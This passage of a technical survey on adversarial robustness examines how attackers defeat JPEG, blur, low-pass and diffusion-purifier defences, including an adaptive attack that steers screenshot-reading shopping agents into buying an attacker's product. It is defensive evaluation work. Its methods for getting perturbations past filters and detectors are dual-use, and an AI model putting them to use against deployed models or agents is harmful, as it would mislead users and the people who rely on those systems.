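JPEG is harder to attack with gradients because it rounds. The function $\mathrm{round}(c/q)$ is a step function, with zero slope everywhere except at the jumps, where the slope is undefined. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) reports a gradient of exactly zero through ordinary JPEG at qualities 50, 75 and 90, so PGD would have no direction to follow and the defence would look perfect.

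Athalye and colleagues introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to replace gradients that a defence has made useless, which they call "obfuscated". The attacker runs the real JPEG on the forward pass, then computes gradients on the backward pass as if JPEG were a smooth function with nearly the same output. The simplest choice is the identity function, since a compressed picture looks much like the original. A finer version replaces only the rounding step and differentiates the rest of JPEG exactly. In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, this version gave non-zero gradients at all three quality settings.

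Each step of such an attack is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The approximation must also be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on the forward pass as well, the attacks became much weaker or failed completely, presumably because they were optimised against a different system from the one deployed.

They used these methods to attack five input transformations, including JPEG, that another team had proposed for ImageNet. The strongest transformation had kept more than 60% accuracy in that team's tests. The new attack reduced that accuracy to 0%, with perturbations whose $\ell_2$ norm was about 1% of the image's, and made the classifier choose whichever wrong class the attacker wanted. The identity approximation was enough to attack JPEG.

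The identity is a poor choice for a plain low-pass filter, though, because it leaves the gradient unfiltered, and the attacker again uses budget on frequencies that the filter deletes. In the linear model, the attack does the same damage as one that ignores the filter. An evaluator should use the exact gradient wherever one exists.

Evaluators also need to tell a strong defence from a broken attack. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a broken attack: a larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate, an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero, a single-step attack works better than an iterative one, or a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one.

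### The filtered gradient attack

Shaham and colleagues derived a filter-aware attack by rewriting the picture in terms of the waves that the filter keeps and those it removes:

$$x = D_r z_r + D_f z_f.$$

The columns of $D_r$ are the retained waves, those of $D_f$ are the filtered ones, and $z_r$ and $z_f$ are their coefficients. The attacker changes only $z_r$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z_r$ is $D_r^\top \nabla L(x)$, and multiplying by $D_r$ turns it back into a picture:

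$$D_r D_r^\top \nabla L(x).$$

For Fourier waves, $D_r D_r^\top$ is the ideal low-pass filter $P$, so the attack simply filters the gradient. The derivation works equally well for wavelets or principal components. Shaham and colleagues used the filtered gradient in a single FGSM step, and also tried a one-step BPDA attack with the identity. Each of the two contains half of the exact calculation:

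| Attack | Picture at which it takes the gradient | Filters the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered gradient | Original | Yes |
| BPDA with the identity | Filtered | No |
| Exact gradient | Filtered | Yes |

The first and last rows coincide in the linear model, but not in a real network, where the gradient depends on the picture.

JPEG held up best of the six defences under both attacks. This is weak evidence in its favour, because both attacks took only one step. The filtered gradient attack is also poorly suited to JPEG, because it compresses the gradient as if it were a picture instead of differentiating through JPEG, and the result depends on how one scales the gradient first.

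### Searching the low frequencies

An attacker without gradients can query the defended system and observe its outputs. But most random pixel changes are largely high-frequency, so the filter removes much of them and the query is wasted. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) therefore restricts the search to low frequencies.

Guo and colleagues modified the boundary attack, which needs only the predicted label. The attack begins with a random picture that the model already gets wrong, takes a small random step, moves slightly towards the original picture, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. They built the random steps from only the lowest cosine coefficients. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. An attack counted as successful if the mean squared error was below 0.001, a typical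 change of about 8/255 per pixel. For a second attack, which estimates gradients from the model's scores and aims at a chosen wrong class, queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444.

Restricting the attack to low frequencies mattered more when the researchers put JPEG compression at quality 75 in front of the network, or reduced the colours to three bits per channel. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress in 30,000 queries, while the low-frequency version brought the average error down to about 0.001 without any information about which transformation was in place. *Guessing Smart* (2018) reports a similar gain in efficiency from Perlin noise, a smooth random texture used in computer graphics.

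The linear model shows when such a search should save queries. Suppose a band contains $k$ of the $d$ coefficients and a share $\rho$ of the gradient's energy. A random perturbation inside the band does typical damage of $\|g\|\sqrt{\rho/k}$ per unit of size, against $\|g\|\sqrt{1/d}$ for one drawn from all frequencies. The ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho\, d}{k}},$$

which exceeds 1 only if the band's share of the gradient energy is larger than its share of the coefficients. On an unfiltered model with a flat gradient, a low-frequency search would save nothing. The ResNet-50 must therefore be especially sensitive at low frequencies, which agrees with the gradients that Maiya and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

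Random noise caused the most errors when Guo and colleagues kept only the lowest eighth of its frequency coefficients in each direction, or 1/64 of the total. In a 224-pixel picture, that band ends at 14 cycles per picture. A low-pass filter that removed any of this band would also remove more than 40% of the picture's contrast energy under the $1/f^2$ law, so almost any usable low-pass filter lets these perturbations through.

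### Varying the band against leading defences

Restricting an attack to low frequencies also shrinks its search space, and that alone might explain its success. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* separates the effect of frequency from that of search size by comparing four masks that keep equal numbers of cosine coefficients: the lowest, the highest, a middle band and a random selection. The attack was a variant of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. The tests used 1,000 pictures, with a budget of 16/255 for causing any error and 32/255 for causing a chosen one.

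The experimenters attacked the four best defences from the 2017 NeurIPS contest. Each defence puts a preprocessor in front of classifiers that include an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet, and the experimenters rebuilt all four around that one network. The preprocessors were a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations, and a median filter. The experimenters computed the perturbations on the network without its preprocessor or on other networks, so strictly speaking the attacks did not take the filter into account. But they relied on a correct guess that the defences would leave low frequencies intact.

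The low band always outperformed the other three, so the size of the search space does not explain its advantage. The preprocessors added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations. The attack succeeded as often with the winning entry's denoiser as without it, even when aiming at a chosen class. The adversarially trained network was about as vulnerable to these perturbations as an ordinary one.

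On undefended models, however, the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one. Its success rate was about the same as on the defended models, but the unrestricted attack succeeded far more often than it had on those models. The linear model predicts this, because a perturbation restricted to the passband does damage $\sqrt{\rho}$ with or without a filter, while a filter reduces the damage of an unrestricted perturbation from 1 to $\rho$. Restricting the band therefore weakens an attack unless a defence makes the other frequencies useless.

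The advantage of low-frequency attacks also disappeared on CIFAR-10, which the researchers attribute to the small size of the images, which leaves little room for separate frequency bands. They used ten steps of PGD at 8/255 to attack an adversarially trained model that mislabels 12.9% of clean images. The unrestricted attack succeeded on 54.6% of images, an attack on the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequency coefficients on 46.4%, and one on the lowest 4 × 4 on 26.5%. The 16 × 16 attack used a quarter of the coefficients but still caused about 80% of the errors that the unrestricted attack added.

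### Agents that read screenshots

The newest tests concern agents, vision-language models that read a screenshot and then click or type. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) built a mock web shop that shows five products and let the attacker alter one product's photo by up to 8/255. Their attack, PRAC, makes the model attend mostly to that photo so that the agent buys the product. Without an attack, the agents chose that product about 20% of the time.

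Seip and Hein then compressed the pictures with JPEG at quality 75. They first reused the existing perturbations, and then recomputed them with a differentiable approximation of JPEG in the loop. The agents chose the attacker's product at these rates, in per cent:

| Model | No JPEG | JPEG, unaware attack | JPEG, aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 93.3 | 21.6 | 53.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.5 | 22.2 | 32.4 |
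| Kimi-VL | 97.7 | 19.2 | 34.4 |
| EvoCUA | 75.4 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Average | 87.2 | 22.6 | 41.3 |

JPEG looks like a complete defence when the attack doesn't take it into account. Taking it into account roughly doubles the attacker's success rate, but on average recovers less than a third of the success lost to JPEG. JPEG may help at this perturbation budget, or the attack may not have found the best perturbations. Testing one attack at one quality setting isn't enough to tell which.

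A Gaussian blur of half a pixel lowered the rate on Qwen3-VL to 58.1%, and a blur of one pixel lowered it to 25.1%. These perturbations were optimised without the blur, and Seip and Hein point out that an attacker could include it, as with any fixed transformation. They also object that blur and JPEG change some pixels by far more than 8/255, but that limit applies only to the attacker. The defender only needs to keep the page readable for the agent.

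Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B on similar shop pages and on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. On the shop pages, JPEG and blur stopped PRAC almost entirely, and the agent answered 95.0% to 96.7% correctly. With the same defences against perturbations of up to 64/255 designed to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur, it answered only 28.3% to 31.7% correctly.

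How much JPEG protects depends on which compression the attacker prepared for. On TextVQA at 8/255, Lin and colleagues began with a set of attacks that included one prepared for JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. They then added one prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 and scored each picture on its most damaging attack. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Defence | Prepared for 60–95 | Also prepared for 10–95 |
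|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 20 | 66.9 | 57.1 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 47.9 | 47.1 |

When the attacker prepares for the narrower range of settings, harsher compression looks much safer, partly because it lies further outside that range. The wider range weakened the defence by about ten points at quality 20 and hardly at all at quality 50. These attackers did not know the exact setting, so even a rough guess about the defence helps an attacker.

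In the strongest test, the attacker knew the defence and optimised through it for 60 steps on the same page the agent would see, with a budget of 64/255 and BPDA to handle JPEG's rounding. On 60 pages, the agent's accuracy with JPEG at quality 60 fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. Some of that fall may come from the extra optimisation rather than from knowledge of JPEG. The stored attacks had already made the undefended agent pick the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages, so its accuracy was at most 28%, and 8.3% is well below that limit.

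### Diffusion purifiers at the same clean cost

A diffusion purifier adds random noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, which is supposed to remove the perturbation too. A fair comparison with JPEG has to hold the clean cost constant, since either defence can become more robust by damaging the picture more. Lin and colleagues matched JPEG and other simple transformations to a four-step version of a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, which costs 3.0 points on clean shop pages. In the table, which adds some other settings they tested, "unaware" means the worst of eight stored attacks on each page:

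| Defence | Clean cost, points | Accuracy, unaware | Accuracy, aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

On 273 separate pages, the four-step purifier kept 83.2% against attacks that did not take it into account, while the best simple transformation with the same loss in points kept 44.0%. Harsher compression narrows the gap but loses more points. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% and lost 7.5 points.

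The last column probably overstates the purifiers' robustness. When Lin and colleagues tripled the number of attack steps and added a restart on 20 of the pages, accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95% to 80%. On ten pages they raised the perturbation budget to 128/255, half the brightness range, and the four-step purifier still scored 30%. An attack that large ought to succeed nearly every time, so the purifier's randomness and depth were evidently hindering the optimisation. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the purifiers' scores as upper limits. The size of the purifiers' lead against aware attackers remains uncertain, although the ranking against unaware ones is solid.

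Purifiers that shrink the input also remove high frequencies. Most image-generating models in these defences work on pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, and the official version of Divide-and-Conquer resizes everything to that. On TextVQA, resizing and purifying together lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Running the same purifier on overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points with a vote over 20 purified copies, or 10.8 with an average over four, so most of the loss comes from resizing. Shrinking a square photograph from 1,000 pixels wide to 256 leaves at most 128 cycles per picture, so a capital E has to be about 20 pixels tall in the original to stay legible.

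### Whether the filter forces larger perturbations

A defender can accept all these results and still argue that a filter makes attacks harder, because a perturbation confined to the passband has to be larger or easier to see. The linear model supports this, since a filter-aware attacker needs $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ times the original budget to do the same damage.

Guo and colleagues measured the increase on their undefended ResNet-50 by running the C&W attack with fewer and fewer low-frequency coefficients. The table converts their mean squared errors into ratios of perturbation size and compares them with the prediction for a flat gradient:

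| Share of coefficients kept | Predicted increase, flat gradient | Measured increase | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 8 times | 1.6 times | 100% |
| 1/256 | 16 times | 2.4 times | 95.5% |
| 1/1,024 | 32 times | 2.4 times | 56.0% |

The measured increase is far smaller than the flat-gradient prediction. If the linear model holds, a 1.6-fold increase means the lowest 1/64 of the coefficients contains about 40% of the gradient's energy. The last row probably understates the difficulty, since the attack failed on almost half the pictures.

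On CLIP, by contrast, Nie and colleagues needed about eight times the budget at low frequencies, while the linear model predicts about three. They used an $\ell_\infty$ budget and measured how far CLIP's embedding moved, so the two results are not directly comparable. But they show that a defender cannot assume a penalty without measuring it on the model being defended.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) reports that compressing images with JPEG at quality 75 before passing them to an ImageNet DenseNet did not noticeably increase the estimated size of the smallest successful perturbation. This result is partly due to the method, which estimates that size from gradients computed with BPDA, and those gradients are nearly the same with JPEG as without it.

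Two perturbations with the same $\ell_\infty$ norm can differ greatly in how noticeable they are. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, perturbations at 16/255 were hard to see when their frequency was unrestricted, but plainly visible when they were confined to the lowest 128 × 128 coefficients or fewer, although people could still tell what the pictures showed.

Making an attacker need a larger or more visible perturbation protects the defender only if something stops the attacker from using one. When the budget is tight, this need can greatly reduce an attack's success. When Seip and Hein halved PRAC's budget to 4/255 on Qwen3-VL without retuning the attack, its success rate on 12 products fell from 98.6% to 60.3%. In the linear model, a filter that leaves a quarter of the gradient's energy in the passband has the same effect as halving the budget.

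The filter may change nothing if the attacker's perturbation budget is larger than the attack needs, as with a budget of 8/255 against CLIP, which PGD already defeats at 1/255. Visible perturbations also don't help the defender much if nobody inspects the image, or if people notice the change but don't find it suspicious. In a test by Lin and colleagues, two people sorted product photos perturbed by up to 64/255 and recognised the products at least as accurately as in the clean photos. A shopper might well mistake such a photo for a badly compressed one. Retraining the classifier behind the filter further reduces the filter's penalty on the attacker.

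### Secret and random cut-offs

The defender might instead keep the cut-off secret. In the worked example with a flat gradient and a true cut-off of 40 cycles, an attacker who knows the cut-off does 36% of the unfiltered damage. Guessing 20 leaves part of the passband unused, and guessing 80 wastes budget above the cut-off. Either error halves the damage to 18%, which is useful but far from complete protection. The range of plausible cut-offs is also narrow, because the defender has to keep enough of the picture to classify it, and an attacker who can query the system may be able to find the cut-off.

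Choosing a new cut-off at random for each input prevents the attacker from finding the exact value. The standard response is to optimise the average loss over the random transformations $t$, using

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla L(t(x))\big].$$

At every step the attacker samples several transformations, computes a gradient through each and averages them. This is called expectation over transformation.

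If the defender picks a cutoff of 20, 40 or 80 cycles with equal probability, an attacker who knew each choice in advance would do 42% damage on average. An attacker who knows only the probabilities does best by following the average filtered gradient, with an expected damage of 34%. Always using 40 cycles would give 36%, so choosing at random reduces the damage by two percentage points, but it also puts a third of all clean pictures through the harshest filter, the 20-cycle one.

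Published tests combine many transformations, so they do not isolate the effect of a random cut-off, but their results are discouraging. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads each picture. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought it computationally impossible to attack over many more random patterns. Averaging the gradients reduced accuracy to 0% at 8/255, even when a picture counted as broken only if the model misclassified it in all ten trials.

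A more ambitious defence, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), applies a random sequence of transformations with random settings. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), these include JPEG compression, added noise, denoising and changes to the Fourier transform. Its developers had tested it with BPDA, using small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt it for Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, and attacked it at 16/255. On a version with only differentiable transformations, the three ways of computing the gradient gave very different accuracies:

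| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation networks | 65.3% |
| Identity | 41.3% |
| Exact | 26.1% |

All three rows test the same defence. Most of its apparent robustness came from bad gradients, and the elaborate approximation did worse than ignoring the transformations.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tuned a defence of this kind as well as they could, choosing from 33 transformations that included four blurs and three kinds of lossy compression. An attack using ordinary expectation over transformation left the defence with 70.8% accuracy. Their own attack, which reduces the randomness in the gradient estimates and uses a better optimiser, left it with 6.3%. Accuracy levelled off only after more than a thousand steps, so a short attack can make a random defence look much stronger than it is.

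AutoAttack is misleading here too. Even with averaging over ten random draws, it only reduced the tuned defence's accuracy from 89.0% on clean images to 85.5%. AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it, and with a random defence that mistake may be due to an unlucky draw.

Random transformations did somewhat better on CIFAR-10, where the tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy against perturbations of 8/255 under the stronger attack. An adversarially trained network with no randomness kept 45.3%, and its clean accuracy was almost the same.

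## Low-pass filters inside larger defences

A plain low-pass filter removes detail from every input. Many newer designs avoid this by keeping the original image and using the filtered copy only as a reference, either to detect an attack or to guide a repair. Others put the filter inside the network and train the two together.

### Comparing outputs before and after filtering

Blurring rarely changes the label of a clean picture, but it often restores the original label of an attacked one. Dang and Matsui (2019), in *Automated Detection System for Adversarial Examples with High-Frequency Noises Sieve*, used this difference to build an early detector. It records the most probable class of the unfiltered picture, blurs the picture with a Gaussian or median filter 3 or 5 pixels wide, and rechecks that class's probability. The detector flags the picture if the probability drops by more than a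 threshold.

The test of the detector used Inception-v3, 1,000 clean ImageNet pictures and 2,000 pictures that FGSM or PGD had changed to make the network classify them as ostriches. The Gaussian version detected 1,994 of the attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 45 clean ones. The median version detected all 2,000 but wrongly flagged 125 clean ones.

These attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and they were also unusually easy to catch. The ImageNet threshold was a drop of 0.92 in the top class's probability, so the detector can never flag a picture whose top class starts below 92%. In the example Dang and Matsui show, the attack reached 100% confidence. An attacker who stopped at 60% would have gone undetected, even without knowing about the filter.

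In the linear model, an attacker who knows the filter can evade any detector of this kind by keeping the perturbation $\delta$ in the passband. The difference between the two outputs changes by $g \cdot (\delta - P\delta)$, which is then zero. The perturbation can still do damage of $\varepsilon\|Pg\|$, as much as it could do to a model behind the filter. In the linear model, the detector therefore protects no better than the filter, though clean pictures keep their detail.

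Nie and colleagues compare CLIP's embeddings instead of the probability of one class. If $f$ is the image encoder and $x_{\text{low}}$ is the picture after a Gaussian filter of radius 40, they compute

$$C(x) = \cos\big(f(x), f(x_{\text{low}})\big)$$

and treat the picture as attacked if $C(x)$ is below 0.85. This test doesn't depend on the model's confidence or on a list of classes, so it also works for tasks such as captioning. They tested it on 15 datasets with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. The chance that a random attacked picture scored lower than a random clean one was above 95% on every dataset and mostly 98% to 99%. The test adds 0.8 milliseconds to the 3.4 that CLIP needs for a clean picture.

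### Correcting the flagged picture

Detection alone leaves the system without an answer for the flagged pictures. The full defence of Nie and colleagues, Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR), tries to repair them by adding a small perturbation of its own:

1. Blur the picture and compute $C(x)$. If it is at least 0.85, give CLIP the original picture.
2. Otherwise, start with a correction $\delta = 0$ and compute the gradient of
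$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x_{\text{low}})\big) - \cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big).$$
3. Move every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises this score, and keep the total correction within 4/255. Repeat for three steps.
4. Give CLIP the version with the highest score.

The first term pulls the embedding towards that of the blurred copy, and the second pushes it away from that of the attacked image. At $\delta = 0$ the second term has no gradient, because the similarity of an embedding to itself is at its maximum, so the blurred copy alone determines the direction of the first step. The corrected image keeps its fine detail because no pixel changes by more than 4/255.

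Nie and colleagues removed parts of CSR to see what each one contributed. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD at 1/255, with their plain-blur baseline for comparison:

| Version | General objects | Fine-grained classes | Scenes | Specialised domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blur | 50.0 | 32.6 | 16.9 | 21.8 |
| Attraction only | 51.6 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 23.3 |
| Repulsion only | 44.7 | 33.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 |
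| Both, without choosing the best step | 68.5 | 65.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Full CSR | 69.8 | 65.3 | 44.6 | 40.3 |

Attraction alone is only slightly more accurate than giving CLIP the blurred picture, which makes sense if attraction mostly reproduces that picture's embedding. Adding repulsion raises accuracy by another 17 to 32 points. The filter provides the test and the initial direction, but most of CSR's advantage over a blur comes from moving away from the attacked embedding.

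Averaged over all 16 datasets, CSR reached 58.1% against this attack, while R-TPT, the best of the other defences, reached 51.2%. CSR took 26 milliseconds for an attacked picture, about a seventh of R-TPT's time. Against 50-step attacks at 4/255, CSR's accuracy in per cent was:

| Datasets | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack (APGD only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 78.7 | 78.0 | 66.4 |
| Fine-grained classes | 74.8 | 75.4 | 60.3 |
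| Scenes | 39.8 | 43.8 | 34.2 |
| Specialised domains | 39.0 | 43.2 | 32.6 |

Under PGD, three of the four groups scored higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Accuracy on general objects rose from 69.8% to 78.0% when the attack increased from 10 steps at 1/255 to 50 steps at 4/255. An attack that becomes less effective with a larger budget is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed.

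Nie and colleagues suggest that an attack reveals information about the decision boundary. An ordinary attack pushes the embedding away from the correct caption, so a defence that pushes it back is likely to move it towards that caption. Results for other attack goals on ImageNet support this. CSR kept about 60% accuracy against ordinary attacks at 4/255, but only 45% to 47% when the attack aimed for a chosen wrong class and 48% to 50% when it used no label. FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked pictures, scored 46% to 47% in all three cases, although its clean accuracy was only 48.0%, compared with 62.5% for CSR.

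CSR also works outside classification. LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images, described 21.3% of attacked pictures correctly without CSR and 64.3% with it. For Qwen2.5-VL, which has its own image encoder, the figure rose from 18.0% to 57.0%. Both attacks had a budget of 16/255. The researchers computed LLaVA's perturbations on the version of CLIP it uses, and Qwen2.5-VL's on a group of other models.

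### Patches and colour changes

Nie and colleagues also tried two attacks with no limit on how far a pixel may change. One replaces a 32 × 32 pixel corner of the picture, about 2% of its area, with an optimised patch. The patch reduced plain CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.0%, and CSR restored it to 57.3%. The researchers attribute the recovery to the filter, which suppresses much of the patch's signal.

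The filter is quite mild. In a 224-pixel picture, a Gaussian mask of radius 40 corresponds to a blur of about 0.9 pixels, which removes the fine texture of a patch but leaves shapes several pixels wide. An attacker who optimised the patch with the blur applied could probably use coarser shapes, like the stop-sign stickers that remained effective after a small input blur.

Against the attack on colour curves, CSR scored 3.7%, barely more than plain CLIP's 2.2%. Blurring doesn't remove the altered colours, so the blurred copy is no longer a safe reference. Even if the test flags the picture, the attraction term pulls it towards another wrong embedding.

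### Attacking the test and the correction together

Every attack that Nie and colleagues ran, including those in the appendix, optimised a loss on plain CLIP without accounting for CSR. A filter-aware attacker could add a loss term that keeps $C(x)$ above 0.85, so that the picture reaches CLIP uncorrected, or compute gradients through the three correction steps.

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, ran attacks of this kind on a closely related defence. ATAC uses no filter. It compares a picture's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of five altered copies, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. If the copies all shift the embedding in nearly the same direction, ATAC assumes an attack and moves the embedding seven times the average shift in that direction. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would strengthen the attack, so this is presumably a slip.)

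The factor of seven can move the embedding past its clean position. Suppose an attack displaces the embedding by $a$ and the altered copies undo this completely. Their average shift is $-a$, so moving by $-7a$ puts the embedding at $-6a$ relative to its clean position. If the attack pushed the embedding away from the correct caption, the result is likely to be closer to that caption than the clean picture was.

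ATAC's accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 4/255 averaged 80.9% over 13 datasets, compared with 60.2% on clean pictures. When Su and Balogh raised the budget to 127.5/255 on six of the datasets, accuracy increased to 88.7%. That budget is large enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so an attack designed for the defence could leave nothing to recognise. Attacks that revealed less about the correct label were much more effective. Accuracy fell to 37.5% with an attack that used no label and to 35.4% with one that aimed for a chosen wrong class.

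Su and Balogh then designed two attacks with full knowledge of ATAC. "Avoid" is meant to scatter the shifts so that the correction never starts, while "Lure" triggers the correction and maximises the loss of the whole system. Average accuracy on six datasets fell from 76.7% to 24.3% under Avoid and to 7.2% under Lure. They also tested TTC, which pushes a picture away from its attacked embedding without using a filtered copy as a guide. Two attacks adapted to TTC lowered its accuracy from 16.5% to 2.8% and 1.3%.

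Lure may work better than Avoid because a large correction can also magnify whatever the attacker puts into it. Another reason, according to Su and Balogh, is that Avoid's two goals conflict, because raising the loss tends to align the shifts that the attack is meant to scatter.

CSR has the same two parts, a consistency test and a correction that moves away from the attacked embedding. Its score of 58.1% is against attackers who don't know about the defence. An adaptive attack could lower that score considerably, because CSR's filter is fixed and differentiable, which makes an exact gradient easier to compute than with random transformations.

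### Burying the perturbation in noise

Diffusion purifiers, like those tested on agents that read screenshots, begin by mixing the picture $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon.$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step $t$ grows, so the picture is noisier at later steps. A trained network then predicts the noise, which gives an estimate of the clean picture. The purifier uses this estimate to produce a slightly less noisy version and repeats the process until no noise is left.

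The noise acts somewhat like a low-pass filter, although this process contains no explicit filter. A typical purifier stops adding noise after 100 of 1,000 steps. With a common noise schedule, $\bar\alpha_t$ is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels relative to the picture. In a 256-pixel picture with a pixel standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range and a $1/f^2$ spectrum, the noise is stronger than the picture at frequencies above about 68 cycles, a little over half the highest frequency. The purifier has to reconstruct most of the detail above that point from what it learned in training.

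Choosing how much noise to add involves the same compromise as choosing a filter's cut-off. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports results for DiffPure, a widely used purifier from 2022, placed in front of an ImageNet ResNet-50 under PGD at 4/255. With noise up to a fifth of the full schedule, robust accuracy was 40.6% and clean accuracy was 74.0%. Increasing the noise to three tenths raised robust accuracy to 48.2% and lowered clean accuracy to 72.9%. At two fifths, robust accuracy fell to 41.7% and clean accuracy to 61.7%.

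### Keeping the low frequencies

The noise also disturbs low frequencies that the attack has hardly changed. Pei and colleagues measured how attacks change the amplitude and the phase of each frequency, and found that both changes tend to grow with frequency. Their purifier, FreqPure, therefore reuses the input's low frequencies while the diffusion model redraws the rest. At every denoising step, it does the following:

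1. Estimate the clean picture and split its Fourier transform into amplitudes and phases.
2. Replace the amplitudes inside a disc around frequency zero with those of the input.
3. Limit the phases inside a second disc to a small range around the input's phases.
4. Transform back and continue with the next step.

Pei and colleagues treat phases more cautiously because attacks affect them at all frequencies, so copying them exactly would also preserve the perturbation. Copying amplitudes has the same problem if an attacker concentrates on them, because FreqPure would copy the change back into the picture at every step, even if the noise had removed it.

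Plain diffusion doesn't have this weakness. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) tested diffusion purification in front of an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 76.7% clean accuracy. Attacks on individual pixels, amplitudes and phases reduced accuracy to 1.2%, 13.0% and 12.7%. Purification raised it to 64.3%, 67.1% and 67.0%, but lowered clean accuracy to about 70%. An attack on low-frequency amplitudes would be a better test of FreqPure than the standard PGD, AutoAttack and BPDA tests that Pei and colleagues ran.

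Ablation tests of FreqPure measured what the low frequencies contribute by removing each part of the defence in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier and running AutoAttack at 8/255. Ordinary diffusion purification gave 71.7% accuracy under attack. Keeping only the amplitudes raised this to 77.4%, keeping only the phases to 76.2%, and keeping both to 77.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.1% with the amplitudes alone, but was 92.2% with both. The tests used 512 images, so differences of one or two points mean little, but the gain of nearly six points is more substantial.

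Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, kept FreqPure's denoising but changed how the purifier adds noise. They divide the input's spectrum into eight bands and give larger weights to bands with lower average amplitude. They convert these weights into a map with one value per pixel and multiply the random noise by it. They aim to put more noise into the weak high-frequency bands, where they expect most of the perturbation to be.

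As published, the formula does not do this. If the noise is independent at every pixel, its expected spectrum is flat, even when its strength varies across the picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big|\sum_n W_n \epsilon_n e^{-2\pi i k n/N}\Big|^2\Big] = \sum_n W_n^2.$$

The right side doesn't depend on the frequency $k$, so the map $W$ can vary the amount of noise across the image but not across frequencies.

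The measured gains from the new noise are small. With CLIP ViT-L/14 on CIFAR-10, ordinary diffusion purification scored 86.5% on clean images and 85.6% on attacked ones. The new noise alone raised both scores by 0.8 points, or four images out of 512. FreqPure alone raised them to 91.8% and 90.2%, and the two together reached 94.1% and 91.0%. Most of the improvement in robustness therefore came from keeping the low frequencies.

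### Purification under stronger attacks

The scores depend heavily on the attack. On a WideResNet-28-10, a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, the published accuracies at 8/255 were, in per cent:

| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| FreqPure | 92.2 | 59.4 | 77.4 |
| MANI-Pure | 92.6 | 61.3 | 78.7 |
| Adversarial training (2021) | 88.5 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

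AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and should reduce accuracy at least as much, yet FreqPure's accuracy was 18 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. BPDA was weaker still, leaving FreqPure with 89.1% accuracy. Both attacks were evidently ineffective against the purifier, so their scores are weak evidence of its robustness. Under the most successful attack on each defence, the adversarially trained network kept 63.4% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for MANI-Pure and 59.4% for FreqPure, though the purifiers' clean accuracy was about four points higher.

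MANI-Pure's much higher scores with CLIP should be treated with similar caution. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 91.0% under PGD and 88.7% under BPDA. On ImageNet, it was 67.3% under both attacks at 4/255, compared with 73.1% on clean images. These attacks used ten steps and averaged ten random draws per gradient, whereas Pei and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 draws for PGD on CIFAR-10. Huang, Wu and colleagues found that more steps hardly changed the results for the defended models, but that would also be expected if the attack could not compute useful gradients through the purifier.

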